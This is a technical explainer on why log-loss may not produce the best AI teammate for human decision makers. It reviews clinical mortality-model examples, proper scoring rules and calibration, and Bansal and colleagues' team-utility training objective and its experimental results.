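# The limits of log-loss for human-AI decisions, and the training objectives proposed instead

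## How AI advice is used and how the models behind it are trained

In AI-advised decision making, a model gives a recommendation, often with a probability, and a person makes the final decision. For example, judges ruling on bail see a defendant's estimated risk of reoffending, and doctors planning a patient's care see the estimated risk that the patient will return to hospital. Bansal (2021), in *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, uses both examples and observes that developers have mostly built such models to be as accurate as possible on their own, as if for automation. The usual training objective is log-loss, which scores the model's predictions without accounting for the person who uses them. Since about 2020, researchers have asked whether this practice makes the joint decisions worse than they could be, and what developers should train for instead.

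*Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions* (Mahendraker, Gutierrez-Asis and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot at an academic medical centre in Indiana. The pilot used a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital within 30 days. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts from the patient's record and turns the sum into a probability. The researchers had built and checked it on the records of 10,389 earlier patients. When a new patient's risk passed a threshold, they messaged the responsible doctor on the second day of the stay. The doctor examined the patient and decided whether to hold a conversation about the goals of care, or to call in the palliative care team.

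The doctors agreed that all 42 flagged patients were at risk. But using their own clinical judgement, they graded 17 as only at mild risk, and they planned a conversation or a palliative consultation for nine. The pilot was small and not randomised, so it is weak evidence on whether the advice helped anyone. It is better evidence that a doctor can accept a model's output and still respond to it in different ways.

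*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* reports a randomised trial with 20,506 cancer patients. Mortality predictions combined with nudges to clinicians raised the share of high-risk encounters that included a serious-illness conversation from 3.4% to 13.5%, though most still did not include one. Because the trial tested the predictions and nudges together, its results don't show how much the model contributed.

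### Advice and deferral

A hospital could also let the software handle the clear cases by itself, marking them as needing no conversation, and send only the doubtful ones to a doctor, who would never see the rest. Researchers call this arrangement deferral. The system, rather than the person, decides which cases go to a human expert.

The distinction matters for training because the designer controls different things in each setup. Under deferral, the designer writes the rule that routes each case, and the expert is either right or wrong on the cases they receive. When a person sees advice and then decides, the designer controls only what appears on the screen, so any training objective aimed at the final decision has to assume something about how the person will respond. In the 19 interviews behind *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool*, clinicians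 named combining a mortality model's predictions with their own expertise as one of the challenges.

### Log-loss

Log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the true answer:

$$\ell(p, y) = -\ln p(y)$$

Here $y$ is the answer that turned out to be true and $p(y)$ is the probability the model gave it. If that probability was 0.9, the loss is 0.105. If it was 0.1, the loss is 2.303, about as much as twenty-two predictions at 0.9 combined. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the average loss over many past cases, and the formula for that loss has no term for the doctor.

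*Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes log-loss, also called cross-entropy, as a frequent training loss for neural networks. *CTPD* (2024) presents a network that predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay. Its developers combine four losses and use cross-entropy to score the classification. The standard way of fitting a logistic regression, maximum likelihood, is also equivalent to minimising log-loss. However, the postoperative mortality model in *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, which developers build by a different procedure.

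Log-loss is popular partly because it suits gradient descent, the method used in most modern training. Gradient descent repeatedly shifts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, so the loss must have a slope. Accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's top answer is right, has no useful slope. Suppose a model gave a probability of 0.30 to the death of a patient who died. If an adjustment raises that to 0.45, the top answer is still "survives" and accuracy doesn't change, but log-loss falls from 1.204 to 0.799. The slope of log-loss with respect to p, the probability given to the true outcome, is $-1/p$. This is never zero, so there is always a direction that lowers the loss. The slope is also steeper the more wrong the model is, going from about −1.1 when p is 0.9 to −10 when p is 0.1.

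A developer who wants an accurate model will usually train it to minimise log-loss. Log-loss is then a surrogate loss, a smooth loss that developers minimise in place of the quantity they care about but cannot optimise directly. They cannot directly optimise the payoff of a joint decision either, because, like accuracy, a person's choice to follow or ignore advice changes abruptly rather than gradually.

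The other reason is that log-loss is a proper scoring rule. A forecaster does best on such a score, in expectation, by reporting its true probability. (The score is strictly proper if no other report does equally well.) Imagine a group of patients who each have a 20% chance of dying, and a model that reports the same probability $q$ of death for all of them. One time in five the patient dies and the loss is $-\ln q$; otherwise it is $-\ln(1-q)$. The expected loss is therefore

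$$-0.2 \ln q - 0.8 \ln(1-q)$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives $q = 0.2$. The table compares log-loss with squared error, the basis of the Brier score that meteorologists introduced for weather forecasts, and with plain absolute error.

| Probability of death reported | Expected log-loss | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.20 | 0.20 |
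| 0.1 | 0.545 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 (the truth) | 0.500 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.592 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

If one in five patients in a group die, average log-loss and squared error are both lowest when a model reports a risk of 0.2. Average absolute error is lowest at zero, so a model that minimised it would report that these patients face no risk. Under log-loss, reporting 0.1 instead of 0.2 raises the average loss by roughly 0.04. This increase is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and reported probabilities, as *On loss functions and regret bounds for multi-category classification* (2020) sets out.

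Other losses are also strictly proper, so propriety alone does not explain why log-loss is the default. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) compares ordinary cross-entropy training with training on another strictly proper score, which generally gave worse accuracy and worse uncertainty estimates. Two losses can have the same ideal minimum but differ considerably in how easily gradient descent gets near it. A new objective may therefore train poorly even if its ideal solution is good.

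### Calibration and capacity

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right: of the cases given 80%, 80% are correct. For a yes-or-no outcome, Silva Filho and colleagues write it as

$$P(Y = + \mid f(X) = s) = s$$

which means that among all cases to which the model $f$ gives the probability $s$, a share $s$ turn out positive. One case can never settle whether a model is calibrated. If the forecast was 80% and no rain fell, the forecast may have been perfectly good.

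A calibrated model can be useless to a doctor if it gives every patient the same risk. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017), in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*, assembled a widely used set of 21,139 intensive-care stays, in which 13.23% of the patients died. A model that gave each of these patients a 13.23% risk would be calibrated on that set and 86.8% accurate, since its top answer would always be "survives", but it would not help a doctor tell one patient from another. Log-loss does penalize this. Silva Filho and colleagues show that any proper score splits into a calibration loss and a refinement loss, which comes from giving the same probability to cases that end differently. In their worked example of ten cases, a log-loss of 1.12 divides into 0.29 for calibration and 0.83 for refinement. The constant mortality model would have a log-loss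 of about 0.39, all of it refinement.

A model can reach a low total loss by separating cases well while its stated probabilities remain off. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) makes this point about complex models in particular, but simple models can be miscalibrated too. When Harutyunyan and colleagues plotted predicted against actual death rates, their neural networks looked reasonably calibrated by eye, while logistic regression consistently overestimated the risk. Propriety guarantees calibration only at the minimum of the loss over all possible forecasts, and a model trained on limited data may be some way from that minimum.

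Calibrated probabilities let people make decisions based on how bad they consider each kind of error. Suppose a doctor thinks that missing a needed conversation is four times as bad as holding an unneeded one. The doctor's best rule is then to hold the conversation whenever the predicted risk is at least $1/(1+4) = 0.2$. A colleague with different priorities can use a different threshold without retraining the model. This is a serious argument for leaving the person out of the training objective and training the model only to get the probabilities right.

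The argument depends on the probabilities being right, though, and that can depend on the choice of score. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) notes that every proper scoring rule corresponds to a weighting over decision thresholds. The Brier score weights them all equally, while log-loss puts more weight on those near 0 and 1. The weighting makes no difference if a model can output the true probability for every case, because the true probabilities minimise every proper score. Otherwise, it determines which errors remain after training, and a doctor with a threshold of 0.2 may be left with errors near 0.2, where they can change the decision. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* also cites earlier work showing that different proper scores can rank the same models differently.

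Whether a model can output the truth for every case depends partly on its capacity, meaning how complex a pattern it can represent. Suppose the risk of death is high at both very low and very high body temperatures. A logistic regression with temperature as its only input can only make the predicted risk rise steadily or fall steadily, so it will be wrong at some temperatures however much data it is trained on. A neural network can represent the high risk at both extremes. The training loss determines how a low-capacity model distributes its errors across cases.

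### The assumption in dispute

Developers commonly minimise log-loss, keep the most accurate version of the model, and hand it to the people who will use it. They assume, though few say so, that a better stand-alone model makes a better team. This is true in the extreme case where the person copies every recommendation, because the team is then exactly as accurate as the model. It is much less obvious when the person follows some recommendations and overrides others, and in the earlier studies of AI explanations that Bansal tabulated, the team did worse than the AI alone.

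Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing AI for Teamwork*, brought the assumption into the open and named log-loss as the obstacle. They ask whether the best-ranked tennis player is necessarily the best doubles partner, and answer no. The analogy proves little by itself, but there is a definite mechanism behind it. In their setting a person either accepts the AI's recommendation or solves the task unaided, at some cost in effort. The model's accuracy then affects the outcome only in the cases where the person accepts, whereas log-loss counts every case. They call log-loss "the most popular loss function" and judge it insufficient because it leaves out team utility, the payoff of the final joint decision less the cost of the person's effort. Their own replacement brought mostly small gains, and they called for further work on human-centred optimisation problems. The peer-reviewed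 version appeared in May 2021 as *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*

AI systems have become far stronger since then, so whether the problem persists has to be asked of each result separately.

The complaint against log-loss combines two separate objections. The first is that the logarithm may be the wrong way to score advice, and that developers should minimise something else. Doing so gives up the smoothness and propriety described above unless the new loss has them too. The second objection is that the loss is applied to the wrong answer. Developers can address this by keeping log-loss but applying it to the answer that the person and the model reach together, instead of to the model's own output. This requires specifying, before training starts, how the person's answer depends on the model's.

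## When minimising log-loss gives a worse teammate

There is a good argument for training on log-loss no matter who will use the model. If the model can represent any pattern and has unlimited data, training can set the prediction for each kind of case separately. Because log-loss is a proper scoring rule, each prediction then settles at the true probability given the model's inputs. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) sets out this step for yes-or-no outcomes.

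Now give that probability, $p$, to a rational person who has no other information. They can work out the expected payoff of each option and take the largest:

$$d^*(p) = \arg\max_d \; \big[\, p\,U(d,1) + (1-p)\,U(d,0) \,\big]$$

Here $U(d,y)$ is the payoff of option $d$ when the outcome is $y$ (1 for yes, 0 for no). No other way of using the model's inputs does better on average for any $U$, so the developer doesn't need to know the payoffs. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) gives the matching result for calibrated confidence, that a person with no other information does best by comparing the confidence with a threshold.

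For example, suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores -1, and a person can solve any case correctly without help, but the effort deducts 0.5 from their score. Bansal and colleagues use these values in their main experiments. Accepting advice that is right with probability $c$ scores $c-(1-c)=2c-1$ on average, and solving the case scores $1-0.5=0.5$. The person should therefore accept the advice when $2c-1\ge0.5$, or when confidence is at least 75%.

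The defence also tolerates some imperfection in the model. Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, consider a forecaster who reports $q$ when the truth is $p$. They prove that the resulting excess in log-loss limits the excess in every smooth, convex and strictly proper loss for yes-or-no outcomes, up to a constant that depends on the loss. For squared error the inequality is

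$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) \ge (p-q)^2$$

where the left side is the excess log-loss. By contrast, a model trained purely for accuracy can have an unbounded log-loss. The team's payoff jumps at 75% confidence, so it is not one of these smooth losses. But the inequality still helps, since a model whose log-loss is close to the lowest possible must have most of its probabilities close to the truth, and will seldom put a case far on the wrong side of the threshold.

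### Where the defence fails

A low-capacity model cannot set each prediction separately, so it gains accuracy on some cases by losing it on others. Minimising log-loss makes this trade-off without accounting for which predictions the person will accept.

Research on decisions in general supports this. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of fitting a model whose output feeds a decision, such as how much stock to order. A developer can fit the model by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising log-loss, and then choose the best decision given the fitted model. Or the developer can fit the model so that the resulting decisions cost as little as possible on past data. If no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the truth, fitting to the decisions is at least as good with unlimited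 data, and its cost generally approaches its limiting value faster as data grows.

The ranking reverses when some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the truth. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) proves that maximum likelihood then leads to better decisions, given enough data, and Elmachtoub and colleagues find that it can keep an advantage when the model is only slightly wrong. Limited data makes any model's probabilities somewhat inaccurate, but that alone is not a reason to abandon log-loss. A model that cannot fit the truth is a stronger reason, and *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) notes that fully correct models are rare in practice. None of this work involves people taking advice. The theory also assumes that costs change smoothly with the model's parameters, whereas a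 person's choice between accepting the AI's advice and solving the task themselves changes abruptly.

Even a model that reports the true probability can be a poor teammate if the person misreads it. Suppose the model is correctly 90% confident, but the person in the team above discounts machine advice and accepts it only when the reported confidence is at least 95%. They will solve the case themselves for a payoff of 0.5, when accepting would have yielded 0.8 on average. If the model reported 96% instead, the person would accept its advice. But its log-loss on such cases would rise from 0.325 to 0.359, so training on log-loss discourages the report that would help this person most.

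Not every kind of irrationality does this. Bansal and colleagues suggest modelling an irrational user as someone who accepts advice above the threshold only with some probability below 1. If users accept all such advice at the same rate, good advice helps less often, but reporting the true probability is still best. This argument for reporting the true probability fails when people systematically misread confidence.

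Log-loss also fails when the person has information the model lacks. A doctor who has examined a patient needs the risk given both the record and the examination, but a model trained on records estimates only the risk given the record. Log-loss also fully rewards the model for information the doctor already has. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* proves that, in infinitely many settings, a rational person with private information may be unable to find the best decision rule from perfectly calibrated confidence.

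A system that can defer to an expert must also choose who decides each case. A model might assign its answer a 74% probability of being right on two kinds of case, while the available expert is right on 60% of one kind and 95% of the other. Leaving aside the cost of the expert's time, the system should keep the first kind and hand over the second. The model's probability is the same for both, however accurate it is, so the system also needs an estimate of how likely the expert is to be right. A developer could train that estimate with log-loss too, which means the failure here lies in the choice of what to predict.

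### A constructed example with two features

The following constructed example uses the payoffs above, with figures chosen so that limited capacity produces a conflict. Each case has a yes-or-no answer, and the two answers are equally common. Feature A is informative on every case and points to the right answer 74% of the time. Feature B is blank on 70% of cases and points to the right answer 90% of the time on the rest. The two features' errors are independent. The model has the capacity to read only one feature.

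A model that reads A gives 74% confidence on every case, so its average log-loss is

$$-0.74\ln 0.74-0.26\ln 0.26=0.573$$

A model that reads B gives 90% confidence on 30% of cases and 50% on the others, where it is guessing:

$$0.3\,(-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.1)+0.7\ln 2=0.583$$

A's confidence never reaches 75%, so the person solves every case and the team's utility is 0.50, the same as without any AI. With B, the person accepts the advice on 30% of cases, for an average payoff of $2\times0.9-1=0.8$, and solves the rest for 0.5. Team utility is $0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.5=0.59$.

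| | Reads A | Reads B | Reads both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 0.573 | 0.583 | 0.485 |
| Accuracy | 74% | 62% | 79% |
| Cases in which the person accepts | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Team utility | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

A developer who compares the one-feature models by log-loss or by accuracy will choose A, and the team would be better off with B.

The conflict disappears when the model has enough capacity to read both features. When B is blank, the model predicts from A with 74% confidence, and the person solves the case. When B is informative, the model follows B, with 96% confidence if A agrees and 76% if A disagrees. The person accepts either way, so they accept the same cases as with B alone, and the team earns the same 0.59. The model with the lowest log-loss is now as good a teammate as any of the three. Reading A as well as B cuts log-loss by nearly 0.1 but doesn't improve the team's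 score.

Log-loss and team performance conflict over a range of some six percentage points in A's accuracy, so the result doesn't depend on 74% falling just short of 75%. Below about 73%, log-loss itself favours B, and A has to reach 79.5% before it serves the team as well as B. If A were right 76% of the time, for example, the person would accept everything and the team would earn 0.52, which is still less than the 0.59 it earns with B. How often real models fall into such a range is an empirical question, and later experiments have measured the effect of capacity.

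The inequality from Painsky and Wornell still holds here, but it gives little protection. The model that reads A has a log-loss 0.088 higher than the model that reads both, so the inequality guarantees only that the average squared error in its probabilities is at most 0.088, which allows typical errors of 0.30.

Bansal and colleagues illustrate the same conflict with clusters of points and two straight-line classifiers. The line that minimises log-loss classifies more clusters correctly, but it runs so close to one of them that the person feels the need to check its predictions there. The other line misclassifies a different cluster but is far enough from this one that the person can accept its predictions there without checking.

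### Log-loss as a sum over thresholds

To see why log-loss ranks A first, it helps to break the loss into decisions. Take the simplest kind, in which someone treats a case as a yes if the predicted probability $q$ is above a threshold $t$. Let a false yes cost $t$ and a missed yes cost $1-t$, which are the costs that make $t$ the right threshold, and call the resulting cost $L_t(y,q)$. Log-loss is the total of these costs over all thresholds, each with the weight $1/(t(1-t))$:

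$$\ell(q,y)=\int_0^1 L_t(y,q)\,\frac{dt}{t(1-t)}$$

When the answer is yes, thresholds below $q$ lead to no mistake and so no loss. At thresholds above $q$ the loss is $1-t$, so the integral becomes $\int_q^1 dt/t=-\ln q$, which is the log-loss.

The general theory comes from Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). Its method for comparing forecasters includes every proper scoring rule and every simple two-way decision as special cases. Buja and colleagues credit earlier versions to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and to Savage in 1971. The weight log-loss gives a decision threshold rises from 4 at 0.5 to about 101 at 0.99, and *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that the weights have no finite total.

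The table gives the average cost of decisions made from each feature in the constructed example. Thresholds below 0.5 mirror those above it.

| Threshold $t$ | Weight in log-loss | Cost with A | Cost with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4.0 | 0.130 | 0.190 |
| 0.60 | 4.2 | 0.130 | 0.155 |
| 0.70 | 4.8 | 0.130 | 0.120 |
| 0.75 | 5.3 | 0.125 | 0.1025 |
| 0.80 | 6.3 | 0.100 | 0.085 |
| 0.90 | 11.1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

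Feature A is better for decisions with a threshold between 0.33 and 0.67. Feature B is better from 0.67 to 0.90 and, by symmetry, from 0.10 to 0.33. A's total weighted advantage in the middle range is 0.042 and B's in the two outer ranges is 0.032, so A's log-loss is lower by 0.010.

The team's payoff depends on far less. Confidence of 75% means a probability of yes of either 0.75 or 0.25, and for a person who follows the acceptance rule, team utility in each case is exactly

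$$1-2\,(L_{0.25}+L_{0.75})$$

With the values from the table, the result is 0.50 for A and 0.59 for B. A's gains in the middle of the range don't help this team, because the person solves those cases anyway.

Squared error, which weights all thresholds equally, also selects A, by 0.192 to 0.202, so the logarithm is not really the problem. Replacing log-loss with another general-purpose score would leave this team no better off. The team needs a score that puts its weight near the threshold the team uses.

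### Would reweighting or calibration be enough?

Developers can already use cost-sensitive learning, which gives more weight to training cases where a mistake would do more harm, such as patients whose deaths a model must not fail to predict. This doesn't help in the two-feature example. A wrong yes and a wrong no are equally bad there, so all the weights would be equal and training would still select A. Bansal and colleagues object that the right weight for a case depends on whether the person will accept the advice, which depends on the output of a model that the developer has not trained yet. They considered alternating between reweighting and retraining, but found in an initial analysis that the process was prone to oscillate.

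Their objection holds for fixed weights, but it doesn't rule out reweighting altogether. A standard algorithm for fitting logistic regression already recalculates its weights from the model's current output at every step. In 2003, Hand and Vinciotti proposed modifying that algorithm so that cases near the decision threshold count for more. Buja and colleagues, who call this approach tailoring, show that it amounts to minimising a proper score whose weights peak at the threshold. In the two-feature example, any score that puts all its weight on confidence levels between 67% and 90% would select B, so the developer would not need to know that the threshold is exactly 75%.

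Buja and colleagues tested tailoring on 724 records from a well-known diabetes dataset. They split the data at random 400 times, fitted an ordinary logistic regression on half of the splits and a linear model tailored to high probabilities on the other half, and compared the losses from the resulting decisions. The tailored model was clearly better at a threshold of 0.95 and slightly worse at 0.50, while the evidence for a benefit at 0.90 was borderline. We would expect this pattern if a simple model must give up accuracy in one region to gain it in another, though the gains were confined to extreme thresholds. Buja and colleagues expect flexible models to benefit much less from tailoring.

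Tailoring also gives up some of log-loss's advantages. With logistic regression, log-loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a false minimum, but peaked weights generally destroy this property. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that a score restricted to a range of thresholds is still proper but no longer strictly proper. If the true probability is outside the range, every forecast on the same side of the range has the same expected score, so a colleague whose threshold is also outside the range could no longer rely on the forecasts. A tailored score also applies only to the model's own output, so it doesn't account for a person's private knowledge or an expert's strengths.

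Calibrating the model after training is an easier remedy. The developer leaves the model as it is and fits a curve that converts its confidence into the observed frequency of being right. But the model that reads A is already calibrated, since its confidence is 74% and it is right 74% of the time. No curve can separate cases to which a model gives the same output. Bansal and colleagues contrast calibration, which adjusts the output of a finished model, with their objective, which retrains the model to do better on the cases where people are likely to rely on it.

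Calibration is enough when the model separates the cases well but states the wrong probabilities. Suppose a model reads B but reports 70% confidence on the cases it gets right 90% of the time. The person would solve every case themselves, for a utility of 0.50. Correcting the 70% to 90% would raise the team's utility to 0.59 without retraining, so it makes sense to try calibration before changing the training objective.

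## Training directly on the team's expected utility

Calibration can't help when a low-capacity model has learned to do well on the wrong cases, so the developer has to change what the model learns. Bansal and colleagues proposed the most direct way, which is to specify the team's utility from each decision and train the model to maximise it. Three years later, in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, Mahmood, Lu and Yin observed that most researchers had taken the AI as given and tried to help people use it better, and named Bansal and colleagues' work as a notable exception.

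### Payoffs and the accept threshold

As before, the person either accepts the model's answer or solves the case unaided. A right decision adds 1 to the team's utility, and a wrong one subtracts $b$, which is at least 1. Solving the case unaided also subtracts $k$ for the person's time and effort.

| | Right decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | $1$ | $-b$ |
| Solve | $1-k$ | $-b-k$ |

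For example, $b=5$ if one bad loan does as much harm as five good decisions do good. Setting the reward to 1 and the utility lost by accepting to 0 doesn't restrict the method, because a developer can rescale other payoffs into this form.

The developer also has to predict what the person will do. Bansal and colleagues assume that the person solves every case with the same accuracy $a$ and always chooses the option with the higher expected payoff. They also assume that the person takes the stated confidence $c$ to be the true chance that the model's answer is right. Accepting is then worth $c-(1-c)b$ on average, and solving is worth $a-(1-a)b-k$. The person accepts when

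$$(1+b)\,c-b \;\ge\; (1+b)\,a-b-k \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c \;\ge\; a-\frac{k}{1+b}$$

The person will therefore accept advice that is somewhat less reliable than their own work, because accepting saves effort. The main experiments use $a=1$, $b=1$ and $k=0.5$, which gives the 75% threshold of the earlier examples. Increasing the penalty for a mistake to $b=5$ raises the threshold to 92%. If $b$ stays at 1 but the person is right only 80% of the time, the threshold falls to 55%.

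### Turning the payoff into a loss

During training the developer knows the right answer $y$ to each case, and the model gives that answer some probability $p(y)$. Bansal and colleagues treat $p(y)$ as the chance that an accepted answer is right. The team's expected utility on the case is then

$$\psi(x,y)=\begin{cases}(1+b)\,p(y)-b & \text{if } c\ge a-\frac{k}{1+b}\\[4pt](1+b)\,a-b-k & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

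The peer-reviewed version of the paper, which Bansal reprints in the dissertation, uses $-\psi$ as the training loss. The table shows the values for a yes-or-no question in the main setting.

| Probability given to the true answer | Person's choice | Expected utility $\psi$ | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | accept | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | accept | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 0.60 | solve | 0.50 | 0.51 |
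| 0.30 | solve | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| 0.10 | accept | -0.80 | 2.30 |
| 0.02 | accept | -0.96 | 3.91 |

Raising the probability of the true answer from 0.30 to 0.60 cuts log-loss by 0.69 but doesn't change expected utility, because the person solves the case either way. This is intended, but it also means the gradient is zero in the solve region, so gradient descent has nothing to learn from there. In the last two rows, the model is confident and wrong, and the person accepts the wrong answer.

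In the two-feature example, the new loss selects the better model, B. Expected utility with A is still 0.50. With B, the person accepts 30% of the answers. Each accepted answer is worth 0.8 when right and -0.8 when wrong, for an average of 0.64, so overall expected utility is $0.3\times0.64+0.7\times0.5=0.542$.

However, the team's actual utility with B is 0.59. The formula gives a lower figure because it scores an accepted answer as if the person had drawn it at random using the model's probabilities. A person who accepts "yes, 90%" answers yes, and is right 90% of the time. If the model reported 100% on these cases instead of 90%, $\psi$ would rise to 0.59, even though no decision would change. So the new loss is not a proper scoring rule. With $b=1$, $\psi$ in the accept region equals 1 minus twice the absolute error. The table of scores for the patients with a 20% risk showed that absolute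 error rewards extreme reports. Bansal and colleagues describe expected utility as encouraging calibrated beliefs, but in the accept region their formula encourages overconfidence.

The 2020 version of the paper used a different loss. There, Bansal and colleagues shifted the utility up so that it could not be negative and took minus its logarithm, partly in order to penalise confident mistakes heavily. In the accept region this gives

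$$-\ln\big[(1+b)\,p(y)\big]=-\ln p(y)-\ln(1+b)$$

which is log-loss minus a constant. In the solve region the loss is flat. The first version therefore kept log-loss and switched it off wherever the person would ignore the advice, while the peer-reviewed version replaced it.

### The experiments

Bansal and colleagues tested the method on two synthetic datasets and four real ones. Scenario1 has 10,000 points in clusters like those in their illustration with two linear classifiers, and Moons has 10,000 points in two crescents. The real datasets cover 1,000 German credit cases, 9,861 credit-risk cases from the company FICO, 6,172 recidivism cases, and 21,139 intensive-care stays in MIMIC, which Harutyunyan and colleagues assembled. Bansal and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network with hidden layers of 50 and 10 units on each dataset, and averaged the results over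 50 random splits into training and test data. They used the accept threshold to simulate the user, so no people took part.

Each model was trained first with log-loss and then with the new loss. The comparison is between the log-loss version that was most accurate during training and the retrained version with the highest expected utility, so it changes both the loss and the rule for choosing which version to keep. Comparing the retrained version with a log-loss version also chosen for its expected utility would have shown how much the new loss contributes by itself.

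The table gives the results for logistic regression with $a=1$, $b=1$ and $k=0.5$.

| Dataset | Accuracy with log-loss | Accuracy after retraining | Expected utility with log-loss | Expected utility after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario1 | 85.8% | 69.3% | 0.524 | 0.626 |
| Moons | 88.5% | 86.5% | 0.687 | 0.766 |
| MIMIC | 88.1% | 87.7% | 0.694 | 0.760 |
| German | 75.4% | 73.9% | 0.529 | 0.529 |
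| Fico | 72.9% | 48.2% | 0.487 | 0.500 |
| Recidivism | 66.9% | 49.9% | 0.485 | 0.500 |

Expected utility rose most on Scenario1, by 0.102, while accuracy fell by 16.5 points. (The paper's text gives the final expected utility as 0.606, but its results table implies 0.626.) On MIMIC, expected utility rose by 0.066 and accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. The neural network's expected utility also rose on every dataset except German, where it fell by 0.027.

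To see where the gains came from, Bansal and colleagues plotted accuracy and utility against the model's confidence. On Scenario1 and MIMIC, the retrained linear model had low confidence less often and was less accurate when it did. It gave high-confidence advice more often, and a larger share of its correct answers fell in the accept region. As expected from the argument about low-capacity models, it gave up accuracy in the solve region to gain confident, correct advice in the accept region.

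On MIMIC, the 2020 version's loss, which includes the logarithm, produced a different trade-off. The linear model became more accurate in the accept region but gave fewer answers with confidence above 90%. It gave more of these high-confidence answers without the logarithm, as we would expect if the peer-reviewed loss rewards overconfidence.

### How much of the gain is real

Expected utility can rise without better answers. On Moons, the neural network's expected utility rose from 0.944 to 0.993 while its accuracy stayed at 100%, so the gain must have come from higher confidence. Some of the added confidence helps the team, because the person stops checking correct answers that were just below the confidence threshold. But utility computed from actual right and wrong answers rose by only 0.006. For the linear model on MIMIC, that utility fell by 0.035, so the 0.066 gain in expected utility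 is not evidence that a real team would do better.

Scenario1 is stronger evidence because utility computed from actual answers also rose, from 0.593 to 0.654. But the log-loss model was a weak baseline. It was right 85.8% of the time, so a person who accepted all its answers would have had a utility of $0.858-0.142=0.716$, higher than the team's with either model. For that person to outperform the log-loss team by this much, the log-loss model must have been right on at least 81% of the cases where its confidence was below 75%. It was badly underconfident, and calibration could have fixed much of that without retraining.

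Bansal and colleagues also searched exhaustively over linear classifiers on Scenario1, which avoids any failure of gradient descent. The classifier with the lowest log-loss had an expected utility of 0.707, and maximising expected utility instead added 0.045. Utility computed from actual answers rose by 0.069, from 0.715 to 0.784. This is the paper's best evidence that the objective itself can matter, but it also suggests that more than half of the 0.102 gain in the main results came from a poorly fitted log-loss model. Bansal and colleagues built Scenario1 to illustrate the conflict between the two objectives, so the result shows that the conflict can occur but not that it is common.

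### When the best model gives no usable advice

On Fico and recidivism, retraining brought expected utility to 0.50 for both kinds of model, which is what the person earns alone, since a perfect solver always receives $1-k$. Bansal and colleagues report that the Fico model learned to be uncertain about every case, and they saw similar behaviour on recidivism. Accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. The person never sees a confidence of 75% or more and so solves every case unaided.

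Withdrawal can be the right outcome, because if a model's confident answers are wrong too often, a person who trusts them does worse than one who ignores the model. In the 2020 version, the log-loss models gave the team lower utility than the person would have had alone on Fico when the penalty for a mistake was 7, and on MIMIC when it was 500. An objective based on team utility can show that a model should not be deployed, something log-loss does not reveal. Bansal and colleagues similarly note that the Fico model was 73% accurate but still had a lower expected team utility than a person working alone.

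A calibrated model, however, cannot harm a person who accepts advice only when the stated confidence is above the threshold. If that confidence is the true chance of being right, accepting the advice is at least as good as solving the task alone. Withdrawal can therefore improve on a miscalibrated model but not on a calibrated one. A developer who finds that training has led to withdrawal should check whether calibrating the original model would do better.

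On Fico, withdrawal cut the team's utility, computed from actual answers, from 0.575 with the original linear model to 0.50. On recidivism, it fell from 0.52 to 0.50. The formula undervalued advice that was helping. Suppose a model is 80% confident on some cases and is right on 80% of them. Accepting its advice is worth 0.60 to the team, but $\psi$ averages $0.8\times0.6-0.2\times0.6=0.36$, which is less than the 0.50 for solving. When confidence matches accuracy, $\psi$ is higher for accepting than for solving only above about 85% confidence, although the person benefits from accepting above 75%. A model with many answers between those two levels can therefore score higher by becoming less confident, even though the team loses good advice.

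### Human accuracy and the cost of mistakes

Bansal and colleagues then varied the person's accuracy and the penalty for a mistake, keeping $k$ at 0.5. The table shows how much retraining raised the linear model's expected utility.

| Dataset | $a=0.8$, $b=1$ | $a=0.9$, $b=1$ | $a=1$, $b=1$ | $a=1$, $b=3$ | $a=1$, $b=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario1 | 0.324 | 0.248 | 0.102 | 0.020 | 0 |
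| Moons | 0.162 | 0.139 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.085 |
| MIMIC | 0.127 | 0.111 | 0.066 | 0.008 | 0 |
| German | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.057 | 0.118 |
| Fico | 0.133 | 0.071 | 0.013 | 0.026 | 0.019 |
| Recidivism | 0.073 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Accept threshold | 55% | 65% | 75% | 87.5% | 92% |

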